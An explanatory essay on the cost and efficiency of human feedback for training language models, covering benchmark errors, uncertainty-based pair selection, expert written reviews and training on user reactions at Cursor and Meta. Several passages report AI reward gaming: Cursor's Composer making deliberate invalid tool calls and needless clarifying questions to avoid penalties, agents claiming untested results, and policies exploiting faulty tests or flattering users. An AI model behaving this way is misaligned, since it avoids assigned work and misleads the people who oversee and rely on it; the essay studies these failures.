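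They are only a rough guide to $\rho$. Llama 3.3 is an update of Llama 3.1, so the old reward model was still scoring a familiar family of models. The new collection was also more than four times as large and covered more code and science, which may explain some of its advantage. Coverage clearly mattered, because when NVIDIA used a reward model trained only on the new multilingual judgements, Arena Hard rose by 7.4 points, less than half the improvement from the older reward model. NVIDIA never collected judgements of Llama's own outputs, so the experiment can't show how much better on-policy judgements would have been.

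### How environments wear out

Environments lose value when their tasks become too easy. The policy learns nothing from a task when every attempt passes, because each reward then equals the average of the others. With 64 attempts per group, a policy that solves a task 99% of the time passes every attempt in about 53% of groups. Tasks that are too hard have the same problem, since a policy with a 1% success rate fails all 64 attempts just as often.

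*Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, a speculative essay about why models cheat on tasks, says that the best training tasks are ones a model probably fails on a single attempt but passes at least once in 64 attempts, and that laboratories try to buy tasks at this level. Tasks may not stay at this level for long. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of programming tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. If a laboratory had bought the same tasks for training, many would have become too easy within a year. The laboratory could plausibly have used them in thirty training runs only if most of those runs were short experiments.

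The software, however, can be reused after a policy has learned the tasks. Once a policy can find and forward a message in a copy of an email program, the developer can write harder tasks for the same copy. SemiAnalysis notes that developers can also combine copies of different platforms. A new task might require the policy to read a request in Slack, look up a customer in Salesforce and reply by email.

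Environments can also contain errors. The best public measurements of these errors come from benchmarks, which resemble training environments but are used to test models. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated these tasks by running tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final decision on each one, judging 200 to be broken. Five experienced software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken. Both reviews covered only flagged tasks, so neither could find errors that the filter had missed.

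Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, and some instructions were misleading, so correct solutions failed. Other tests checked too little, so incomplete solutions passed. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation to use the benchmark. If that estimate is right, a model with a pass rate of 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

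Expert review doesn't prevent errors either. FrontierMath contains original problems written and checked by expert mathematicians, many of which take a specialist hours to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a corrected version in June, and *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the final share of problems with errors at 42%. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

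| Benchmark | Problems reviewed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | The 27.6% that models often failed | At least 59.4% of those reviewed, or 16% of the whole benchmark |
| SWE-bench Pro | All 731 public tasks, using a filter first | 27.4% (AI agents and a researcher) or 34.1% (engineers) |
| FrontierMath | The whole benchmark | 42% |

Training environments may have more errors than these benchmarks because fewer outsiders examine them, or fewer errors because a developer sees thousands of attempts at each task and can remove suspicious tasks.

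Errors in tasks matter more as policies improve. If the tests for 300 of 1,000 tasks reject correct solutions, a policy that solves half of the 700 sound tasks will have 650 failures, 300 of them (46%) on broken tasks. Once it solves 95% of the sound tasks, the broken ones account for 300 of its 335 failures, or 90%. Further improvement on these tasks then comes mostly from satisfying faulty tests, which is one suspected cause of cheating by agents.

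SWE-bench Verified, the predecessor of SWE-bench Pro, appears to have gone through this. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the best score had risen by only six points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. When OpenAI examined the tasks that models often failed, it found that most had flawed tests. It describes a second problem as well, that the benchmark's tasks had increasingly leaked into training data.

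Even so, errors weaken the cost argument only slightly, because a developer has to repair each task only once. Epoch fixed 92% of the faulty FrontierMath problems, and every later model can use the corrected versions. Suppose that 30% of the $1 million task set in the example is faulty and that repairs cost as much as buying new tasks. This adds $300,000 to the purchase price, or $10,000 for each of 30 runs, and lowers the break-even share of judgements only from 83% to 81%. Replacing 30% of the tasks before every run because they have become too easy would lower the break-even share to 33%.

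Epoch AI has already started replacing problems. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 unsolved mathematical problems written in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check proofs. These problems have no answer key that could be wrong, but their formal statements could still contain mistakes, and each problem stops being a test of discovery once somebody solves it.

### What remains of the human work

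A rater's choice between two outputs goes out of date faster than any other part of the rater's work. Prompts stay useful longer because a developer can give them to a new model and ask raters to compare the new answers. NVIDIA took its prompts from two public collections of real conversations with chatbots. But prompts can become too easy. The multilingual prompts dated from before April 2023, and raters reported smaller differences between answers to these prompts than to those in the rest of NVIDIA's collection. NVIDIA suggests that easier prompts may be the reason, though those raters also came from a different vendor.

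Instructions for raters can be reused too. NVIDIA adapted the instructions from its previous data collection, adding that raters should consider whether code had enough comments and followed the usual style. A rubric for an AI grader is also reusable, though someone has to add the new faults that each model develops.

NVIDIA also asked raters to explain each choice in one or two sentences. These explanations can describe faults that could appear in any model's output, such as citing an invented source, which the choices alone do not. Developers can use them to train an AI grader.

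Example answers written by people are even less tied to a particular model. Lambert points out that developers use them to train a base model directly, before there is a policy whose outputs people could compare. An expert's good answer to a legal question can therefore train several generations of models, until the law changes or the models write better answers than the expert.

Raters also keep their training and experience. More than 6,400 people worked on the NVIDIA collection, and those who judged code needed software engineering experience. If the same people are available for the next model, the developer may be able to shorten the calibration period.

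These lasting products lower the cost of judging the next model, but probably not by enough to match environments in the original example. Suppose a fifth of the $500,000 pays for prompts, instructions and training, all of which carry over. To break even with environments that last for 30 runs, 79% of the judgements bought with the rest would have to stay useful. If the environments last for only five runs, about 38% would.

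## Getting the same training effect from fewer judgements

A developer can also save money by using fewer judgements. Raters judge a small share of the current policy's rollouts, a reward model learns from those judgements, and the reward model scores the rest. Ziegler and colleagues already used this method in 2019. In two studies from 2026, researchers try to get more out of each judgement. In one, researchers at Google DeepMind look for the pairs of answers that would teach the reward model the most. In the other, researchers at Stanford and Anthropic ask for a written review instead of a choice.

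This division of labour still counts as on-policy human feedback as long as people keep providing new judgements as the policy changes. Theorists use a looser definition. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, uses "online RLHF" for any setting in which the developer can collect more preferences during training, which covers both live and periodic feedback.

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), Buck Shlegeris argues that overseeing AI is often a question of how much human time each action gets. A good engineer could eventually work out whether an agent's bug fix is sound, but agents produce far more code than engineers can study that closely, so a laboratory has to set a budget per action. Shlegeris suggests that if larger models learn more from each label, the laboratory may do best to buy far fewer labels and spend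 much more on each. At the $111 an hour that Mercor's experts earn, $2.2 million buys about 20,000 one-hour judgements, or about 2,500 that each take a full working day.

He also points out that oversight can fail because the budget covers too few labels or because the labels arrive too late. Needing fewer judgements helps with both.

### Choosing which answers to compare

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared four algorithms. Three appeared earlier as examples of static, periodic and live feedback, and the fourth adds a way of choosing what the rater sees.

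| Algorithm | Whose answers the rater compares | How it picks the pair | When the models learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy's | At random | Once, after all the choices are in |
| Periodic | The latest policy's, with a new policy every 25,600 choices | At random | Both models start again each time, using all choices so far |
| Online | The current policy's | At random from sixteen answers | After every 64 choices |
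| Information-directed exploration | The current policy's | The two of sixteen answers whose comparison is most uncertain | After every 64 choices |

The periodic algorithm needs a lot of computing because it restarts training each period. Over 200,000 choices, it trains about eight reward models and eight policies, each on a larger set than the last, which takes roughly four and a half times the work of a single pass. Shorter periods give better results but require even more computing. The two live algorithms instead adjust the existing models a little after each batch.

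The fourth algorithm, information-directed exploration, needs a measure of the reward model's uncertainty. The reward model starts from the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma language model as the policy. It converts each answer into a long list of numbers, and a small network called a head converts that list into a score. Information-directed exploration adds 100 more heads, each combining a network with fixed random weights and a larger network that learns from the choices.

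The random networks give the heads different initial scores. Training brings these scores closer together for answers similar to those the rater has compared, but the scores still differ for unfamiliar answers. Because all the heads share one language model, they add well under 5% to the number of parameters.

Sixteen answers to a prompt make 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every head predicts the probability that the rater will prefer one answer to the other. The algorithm sends out the pair for which those 100 predictions vary most:

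$$\arg\max_{Y,\,Y'} \ \operatorname{Var}_Z\big[\,p(Y \text{ preferred to } Y' \mid X, Z)\,\big]$$

Here $X$ is the prompt, $Y$ and $Y'$ are two answers, and $Z$ is the number of the head.

A close call can have low or high variance. If all 100 heads predict 50%, the variance is zero, and the rater's choice provides no evidence for one head over another. If half the heads predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is also 50%, but the choice helps to show which half is right. It provides about 0.53 bits of information, out of a maximum of one.

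One of the researchers' prompts asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The heads varied least on the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, and most on "positive" and "Neutral." The heads were untrained in this example, so the variation could reflect only how differently the language model represented the two answers. Once the heads have been trained on some choices, the variation also reflects uncertainty about what raters prefer.

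### Preventing collapse

Earlier online algorithms tended to improve for a while and then collapse. Developers could go back to a version from before the collapse or delay it with a lower learning rate, but either remedy made the final policy worse than it could have been. Asghari and colleagues instead added a small positive constant $\epsilon$, which they call an "affirmative nudge", to the number that tells the policy how good an answer was:

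$$\Psi = p(Y \text{ preferred to } Y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

If the reward model gives answer A a 73% chance of beating answer B, the two answers normally get +0.23 and −0.23. Adding an illustrative $\epsilon$ of 0.02 to both changes these to +0.25 and −0.21. The policy still moves towards A, but the two signals no longer sum to zero.

This plausibly helps because making a bad answer less likely has to make something else more likely, which could be gibberish. The policy samples each token from its five most probable options, so the constant slightly raises the probability of text that was already likely under the policy. This is conjecture, but it would explain why such a small change prevents a collapse.

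The algorithm also uses a KL penalty to keep the policy close to a moving average of its own recent versions, rather than to a fixed starting model as is usual. Each step stays small, but over the whole run the policy can move far from the starting model, which is safe only if the reward model keeps receiving new judgements.

### What the DeepMind experiment found

Performance was measured as the average probability, over 1,000 new prompts, that the rater would prefer the trained policy's answer to the starting policy's. Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match what the offline algorithm achieved only after more than 200,000. The periodic and online algorithms fell in between.

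The tenfold saving therefore comes from several changes. Information-directed exploration uses fresh answers, frequent updates, the affirmative nudge and the choice of pairs, none of which the offline algorithm has. The reward model also matters, because the researchers' attempts to update the policy directly from choices did only somewhat better than offline training. Larger heads alone don't explain the result, since they didn't improve the other algorithms.

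A saving of this size would make live feedback much more practical. Twenty thousand choices make about 312 batches of 64. If 64 raters worked on each batch and returned their labels within 30 minutes, the total wait would be about six and a half days. Each update uses 2,048 answers and 64 choices, so raters would judge one choice for every 32 answers, about the same share as in Ziegler and colleagues' runs. The saving comes from needing fewer updates and rollouts overall.

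### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million choices with their algorithm would match a billion with the offline one. To get this figure, they fitted the following curve to each algorithm's win rate:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here $w$ is the win rate against the starting policy and $n$ is the number of choices. The two policies are tied at 50% when $n = a$, and the exponent $b$ sets how quickly losses shrink as choices increase. If $a$ is 1,000 and $b$ is 0.2, each 32-fold increase in choices halves the policy's losses, so it wins 75% of the time after 32,000 choices and 87.5% after about a million. If $b$ is 0.4, halving the losses takes only about 5.7 times as many choices.

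The projected gain depends mostly on the ratio between the two exponents. Let $b_e$ be the exponent for information-directed exploration and $b_o$ the exponent for offline training, with $a_e$ and $a_o$ the matching constants. The number of offline choices $m$ that gives the same win rate is

$$m = a_o\left(\frac{n}{a_e}\right)^{b_e/b_o} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{m}{n} \;\propto\; n^{\,b_e/b_o - 1}$$

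For the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 choices to 1,000 at a million, $b_e$ must be about 2.2 times $b_o$. Small changes in that ratio have large effects:

| Ratio of exponents, $b_e/b_o$ | Projected gain at a million choices |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 71 |
| 2 | 500 |
| 2.2 | About 1,000 |
| 2.5 | 3,500 |

The experiment had 200,000 training prompts with one choice for each, so the researchers extended the offline curve 5,000-fold to reach a billion choices. The formula also assumes that offline training would eventually win every comparison. Work on overoptimisation suggests that it would level off much earlier, in which case no number of offline choices would match the better algorithm. The tenfold gain was measured, but the thousandfold figure is an extrapolation that depends as much on how slowly static feedback improves as on how well the new method works.

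Even the measured gain comes from a simulated rater. Its choices followed the same Bradley-Terry formula that the policy's reward model uses, so the experiment did not test the algorithm on raters who get tired or on raters with different preferences. Asghari and colleagues argue that the results may carry over to people because the simulator is much larger than the policy and makes choices too complex for a small model to copy easily. That addresses the concern that the simulated rater was too simple, but it does not account for the inconsistency of real raters.

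The same simulator also judged the final policies. If it favored confident but wrong answers and the policy learned to exploit this, the result would have been a higher win rate. The newsletter post *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP* also gives the dependence on a single simulator and the extrapolation as the main reasons for caution.

Asghari and colleagues leave agents to future work. They suggest adding a second model to predict later rewards, because an agent's action may have consequences only much later. Training agents this way would also be expensive, because a developer would have to generate sixteen long rollouts to find one useful pair, and the rater would have to read both rollouts in the pair to make one choice. If each rollout took an hour to read, 20,000 choices would take 40,000 hours and cost about $4.4 million in wages at $111 an hour.

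### Written reviews from an expert

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, take up the situation that Shlegeris describes, in which an expert can judge any output but has time for only a few. Their method has three steps:

1. Train the policy against a cheap AI grader until the expert's scores stop improving.
2. Stop and ask the expert for written reviews of the policy's latest outputs.
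3. Use the reviews to improve the grader, then continue training.

In the first of two experiments, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the second, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI safety research and wrote 1,000-word plans for the best first experiment. In both, another copy of the model being trained acted as the grader. Larger models, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans, stood in for the human expert. The expert model wrote a detailed review of each output, then scored it out of 100.

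To find out how much improvement was possible, Ye and Benton trained each policy directly on the expert's scores. This raised the score by 39 points for stories and 18 points for plans. They expressed every other result as a share of that improvement. Training against the grader with the expert's original instructions achieved 8% of the improvement for stories and 39% for plans before the expert's scores began to fall.

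Ye and Benton first tried to improve the grader by changing only its prompt. The expert model read ten graded outputs and wrote a rubric explaining what to reward. They generated 20 rubrics for stories and 10 for plans, and compared each rubric's scores with the expert's on at least 800 outputs. They used the best three together. After every 50 training steps, they collected 100 more expert reviews to see whether the policy was still improving, and replaced the rubrics when it wasn't.

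The rubrics achieved 35% of the possible improvement for stories using about 3,000 expert reviews, roughly one fiftieth of the number needed to train directly on the expert's scores. Nearly all the benefit came from the early rubrics rather than later revisions.

For plans, the rubrics also achieved about 35% with one thirtieth as many reviews, but this was no improvement on the original instructions, which had achieved 39%. Ye and Benton think a more capable model may benefit less from being told how to grade. Showing the grader a few complete reviews as examples worked even less well in most versions. The exception used separate examples for each story prompt and again achieved about 35%.

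Very little of the expert's time went into teaching the grader. Each rubric used ten reviews, while choosing among rubrics used hundreds and each check for overoptimisation used 100. Better ways of testing a grader might therefore save more expert time than better ways of writing its instructions.

Fine-tuning the grader worked much better. Ye and Benton trained it to reproduce the expert's reviews, reasoning and scores, and added new reviews of the policy's latest outputs at fixed intervals.

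| Task | Reviews at the start | New reviews per round | Training steps per round | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 100% |
| Stories | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | About 80% |
| Stories | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | About 80% |
| Plans | 6,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 100% |
| Plans | 3,000 | 1,500 | 250 | 100% |

For stories, this approach reached full performance with a third as many reviews as direct training, and about 80% of the improvement with as little as a twentieth. For plans, it reached full performance with a tenth. The first batch needs to be large because training the grader on only a few reviews made it agree with the expert less than before.

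The study also adds to the evidence for fresh judgements. Ye and Benton used story graders from successive rounds to each train a new policy from the beginning. The graders agreed with the expert about equally well on the starting policy's stories, but after several hundred steps, the later graders agreed more. Training with the second- and third-round graders achieved full performance. Training with the first grader, which had seen reviews only of the starting policy's stories, didn't. The later graders had also learned from more reviews, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of freshness.

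### Predicting whether a grader will help

Ye and Benton looked for a way to tell in advance whether training against a grader would improve the expert's scores. To a first approximation, the change in the expert's average score $J$ after a small update is

$$\Delta J \approx \eta\;\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{expert}} \cdot A_{\text{grader}}\big]$$

$R_{\text{expert}}$ is the expert's score for an output, and $A_{\text{grader}}$ is how far the grader's score is above or below its average for the same prompt. The constant $\eta$ reflects the size of the update. Suppose the expert gives two stories 70 and 60, while the grader scores them one point above and one point below its average. The expectation is (70 − 60)/2 = 5, so training should help. If the grader ranked them the other way round, the expectation would be −5.

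In practice the formula overestimated improvement, often predicting gains while the expert's scores were falling. Policies sometimes got worse very suddenly, for example by writing incoherent or extremely long stories. A developer who checks how well a reward model agrees with raters would therefore also need to ask raters whether the policy is still improving. Measuring agreement also takes many outputs, since Ye and Benton needed around a thousand to do it reliably.

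### Why choosing samples helped in only one of the studies

The two studies' results appear to conflict on whether it matters which outputs the expert sees. In the DeepMind experiment, choosing uncertain pairs gave better results than choosing random pairs. Ye and Benton compared three ways of choosing stories for the rubrics: at random, those on which ten grades from the same grader varied most, and those on which the grader and the expert differed most. No method produced rubrics that agreed with the expert more than the others did, either at the start or after the policy had changed. Two rubrics written from the same stories differed more than the three methods' averages did.

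Several explanations are possible, but all are conjecture. A rubric draws on only ten reviews, so chance differences in how it is written could easily hide the benefit of better examples. The DeepMind reward model learned from thousands of choices, so a small advantage in each batch could build up.

The measures of uncertainty also differ. When one grader scores the same story ten times, the scores may vary only because the grader is inconsistent. The DeepMind heads were trained on the same choices from different starting points, so their disagreement comes closer to measuring what remains uncertain given those choices.

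How much we gain by choosing what people judge could depend most on the type of feedback. A choice between two nearly identical answers is wasted, so avoiding such pairs helps a lot. Choosing which stories to review in detail helps less, because a detailed review of almost any story contains something useful.

But a third study found little benefit from selection even with simple choices. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested selection on four models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, trained with an online version of DPO. The method picked prompts on which the policy's answers were least predictable, then the pairs of answers with the largest predicted difference in quality. This raised win rates no more than random selection did, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

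Oh and colleagues think that answers from the current policy are already varied and relevant enough for random pairs to work well. If so, part of the benefit attributed to clever selection in older studies may come from on-policy sampling.

Their selection method did make training more stable for the weakest model. When Gemma-2B learned from random pairs to refuse harmful requests, some runs collapsed, and accuracy on general benchmarks fell by about 10 to 12 points on average. With selected pairs, accuracy barely changed. In other runs, a policy won more than 90% of comparisons scored by a weak judge while its benchmark accuracy dropped by over 10 points. The DeepMind study reports only win rates, so its results don't rule out a similar loss of accuracy.

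The method that Oh and colleagues tested also selects pairs on a different basis from the DeepMind algorithm. A large predicted difference in score means that the reward model already predicts the rater's choice with high probability. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the rater has a 95% chance of picking the higher-scoring answer when the difference is 3, compared with 73% when it is 1. Pairs with large differences produce reliable training examples but add little to what the reward model already predicts.

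Reliable examples can still be valuable. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) favours pairs with large predicted differences, and reports results as good as those from static datasets with as little as one sixth of the annotations. Researchers therefore disagree about both what makes a pair worth judging and how much selection helps.

### What the theory adds

Theoretical results show that a sensible-looking method can keep choosing the wrong answers for raters to compare. Many exploration algorithms use optimism, which means the policy tries answers of uncertain quality because they might be good. This works when trying an answer reveals its quality, but a rater who compares two answers reveals only which is better.

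*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example with three answers, where A is worth 1 and B and C are worth 0. An optimistic algorithm that is uncertain how B and C compare with A may generate them more often, and then have the rater compare B with C. That comparison gives no information about A, so the algorithm remains uncertain and repeats it.

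Li and Yan prove that one such algorithm has at least a 16% chance of staying stuck for up to $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. If $r_{\max}/\beta$ is 10, that is about 11,000 rounds. Comparing every new answer with one from the starting model can also fail, because the new answer soon wins so often that the rater's choice carries little information. They instead compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy.

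The DeepMind method avoids this problem because it measures uncertainty about the same comparison it sends to the rater. But it can choose only among sixteen answers the policy has already written, so if a good kind of answer almost never appears, the rater won't see it.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) try to correct this in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by giving the policy a bonus for exploring kinds of answers that past comparisons have covered poorly. In a simple case where the answers differ in only one feature, the bonus after $m$ comparisons involving that feature is proportional to $1/\sqrt{1+m}$, so after 99 comparisons it is a tenth of its original size.

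The improvement over ordinary online DPO was modest. After three rounds, with a reward model as the judge, the win rate was 74.1% instead of 72.5% on prompts like those used in training, and 92.8% instead of 91.2% on general ones. Gains were somewhat larger in programming, where tests decided which of two programs was better. The policy's solve rate on medium-difficulty problems rose from 14.5% to 18.8%. Zhang and colleagues also got better results when both answers came from the current policy than when one came from the previous policy and the other from the starting model.

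Asghari and colleagues' projection assumes that the advantage of exploration keeps growing as choices accumulate. A smaller experiment, in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), suggests otherwise. Pairs were chosen by uncertainty, and at most 3,500 comparisons were used for training. Exploration helped most when there was little data. Once the reward model was fairly accurate, it was better to concentrate on answers that already looked good. The DeepMind experiment used far more prompts and choices, so the returns from exploration may take longer to diminish there.

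### What a written critique adds to a pass or fail

Long agent tasks strengthen the case for written feedback, because a pass or fail gives so little information for the work involved. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that a model learning to predict text gets about 3 bits of information from each token for most of training. In reinforcement learning on long reasoning problems, the model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it learns whether it succeeded, and that result gives it at most one bit. For long agent tasks, Ord estimates less than one bit per million tokens.

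A pass-or-fail judgement provides a full bit of information only if the policy succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 99%, the result is so predictable that it provides 0.08 bits on average.

A 200-word critique from a rater is about 270 tokens, so at 3 bits per token it could contain around 800 bits. Spread over a million-token rollout, that is still almost 4,000 times less information per token than text prediction provides, but it is about 800 times more than a pass or fail provides.

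These are upper limits. Ord warns that a model may not absorb all the information it receives, and some of that information may not matter. Much of a critique's 800 bits would reflect the rater's choice of words. A more detailed score doesn't automatically help either. Ye and Benton's expert model varied by 4 to 5 points when it scored the same work again. With that much noise, a score out of 100 provides only about 1.3 bits if the true quality of stories has a standard deviation of 10 points.

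A critique is useful mainly because it identifies what went wrong and where. If an agent repairs a program correctly but claims that it passed tests the agent never ran, training on only a "fail" makes every step slightly less likely, including the correct repair. If the rater writes that the agent reported results for tests it hadn't run, an AI grader can learn to look for that fault in thousands of other rollouts.

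Ye and Benton's results support this to some extent. They trained one grader to predict only the expert's scores, using as much data as their largest version trained on written feedback. Policies began to exploit it within 200 steps in every round. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the other graders also wrote out their reasoning before scoring, which may have made them harder to exploit. But in a separate test, graders learned as much from written feedback alone as from written feedback and scores together. This matters for human raters, who struggle to give consistent scores.

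*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes another way to use critiques. The policy makes an attempt, receives a critique and writes a revised version. Training then uses the exchange to improve the policy's first attempts, since users won't normally supply a critique. The paper presents text feedback as a compromise, because it contains more information than a score and takes less work than writing a complete example answer.

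Written feedback adds proportionally less rater time on long tasks, where a pass or fail is least informative. If a rater reads a chat answer in two minutes and spends four more writing about it, the critique triples the time spent. If the rater has already spent an hour reading an agent's rollout, ten minutes of writing adds about 17%.

### The missing trials with human raters

Nobody appears to have repeated either of the two main studies with human raters. Oh et al. and Zhang et al. also used models or programs as judges. The closest evidence from human raters is Christiano et al.'s work on Atari games, which also chose pairs by disagreement among reward networks, but its main results don't show how much this selection contributed.

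*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), an earlier DeepMind study, found that choosing queries by uncertainty could reach high performance with far fewer queries. The language model stayed fixed while the reward model learned, so the study didn't test whether the method keeps up with a changing policy.

Human raters could reduce the savings. If a careless rater supplies 2,000 judgements, they make up 1% of a set of 200,000 but 10% of a set of 20,000. Raters with different tastes could also make a pair of outputs look uncertain even when more judgements would never produce agreement. Some methods therefore choose raters as well as outputs. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) mentions one that takes each rater's expertise into account.

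Cost is unlikely to prevent a trial. At two minutes per choice and $31 an hour, 20,000 choices would cost about $21,000 in wages, and the 200,000 needed for the offline comparison would cost about $207,000. A convincing trial would also need different people to judge the final policies, so that behaviour that only the original raters liked didn't count as an improvement.

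## Using the reactions of users instead of paid raters

A company with a popular product already has unpaid users judging its current model. They read answers, keep or delete code, and complain when something goes wrong. They work on tasks they care about, at all hours, and in numbers that no data vendor could match. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that Cursor's autocomplete model alone handles over 400 million requests a day.

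Using the reactions of users largely removes two of the main obstacles to live raters, cost and scheduling. But it makes quality control harder, because users react only to faults they notice, and only if reacting is worth the trouble.

### What each reaction leaves out

| Reaction | What it suggests | What it doesn't record |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up, thumbs-down or heart | The user liked or disliked the answer | Whether the answer was true, and what silent users thought |
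| Accepted or rejected suggestion | The user did or didn't want this code at that moment | Whether accepted code worked later, or what was wrong with rejected code |
| Edit that stays in the codebase | Nobody has found a reason to remove it | Whether anyone has checked it |
| Complaint or correction | Something went wrong, and often what | Faults the user missed, and users who gave up without complaining |
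| Return to the product days later | The user found it worthwhile overall | Which answers made the difference |

A lack of response is especially ambiguous. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's autocomplete training. The imitation logs a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, even if the user only looked away to answer the phone.

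*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) identifies two problems with data from user reactions. The data contains no definite negatives, because a missing reaction can mean dislike or indifference. It also has selection bias, because some answers and some users produce more reactions than others.

Selection bias in who clicks can rank a worse answer above a better one. Suppose a plain, correct answer satisfies 90% of readers, and 0.1% of the satisfied readers click a heart. A warmer but less accurate answer satisfies only 60%, but 0.3% of those readers click. The warmer answer gets hearts from 0.18% of all readers and the plain one from 0.09%, and more data would make a developer more confident in this wrong ranking.

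### Cursor's autocomplete model

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept. Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model has to learn when to show nothing. GitHub Copilot, a competing product, handled this in 2022 with a separate filter that hid any suggestion scoring below 15%. Cursor instead trained the suggestion model itself with a policy gradient.

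In Jain's simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability $p$, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance receives an average reward of 0.15, while one with a 10% chance receives −0.15. The policy therefore maximizes its reward by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance exceeds 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and the possibility of making further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

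Cursor releases each new version of its model to users and trains the next version on their reactions, so the feedback is on the current model's output. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. At the reported rate, users make 25 to 33 million requests in that time, though many of these produce no suggestion.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes on comparable traffic, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was fewer interruptions. If users had accepted 30% of the old model's suggestions, for example, the number of rejected suggestions would have fallen by about 30%.

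Autocomplete suits this method unusually well. The user can judge a suggestion in a second or two, and a bad one does little harm.

### Cursor's coding agent

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor had extended the method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Each cycle has five steps:

1. Collect billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint.
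2. Convert the users' responses into rewards.
3. Update the model.
4. Test the new checkpoint for significant regressions, partly on the company's own benchmark, CursorBench.
5. Release it if the results are good.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy.

Training on actual use avoids two problems with the simulated coding environments in which Cursor normally trains its agents. Cursor finds the user much harder to simulate than the computer, and Federico Cassano says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake.

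Cursor A/B tested versions of Composer 1.5 by giving different users different models. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no baselines, sample sizes or margins of error, so the results show modest improvement at best.

Cursor also found two ways in which Composer had learned to exploit the reward. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the agent made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail. If an agent has a 20% chance of success, and the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, a valid attempt earns −0.6 on average. A discarded attempt earns 0, which is better. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

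Composer also learned to exploit the reward by asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on its edits, so it could avoid a penalty for risky code by asking a question instead of writing code. The share of responses with edits dropped until Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward.

Both tricks replaced a probable penalty with a reward of zero. Tab is meant to do this, because making no suggestion is often the right choice. But an agent shouldn't get a better reward for avoiding a job it was asked to do.

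Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in real use, because users who need working code will object. This is an advantage over a simulated environment, where a cheating model gets a higher score. However, it helps only when users notice the cheating and the reward penalises it. Users can mistake a needless clarifying question for diligence, and Cursor detected that problem by monitoring the rate of edits.

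### Hearts in Meta's chatbot

Flattery is a greater risk in chat than in coding, because users often can't check a response as they could by running code. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model partly on the heart emoji that Meta AI users can attach to a message. They used 100,000 messages with hearts and 900,000 without. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, so collecting 100,000 hearts would take about 100 million messages.

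A reward model learned to predict whether a message would get a heart. The reward model's average score across ten earlier versions of Meta's chat model had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often real users gave hearts.

Meta then trained three versions of the policy with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million user prompts.

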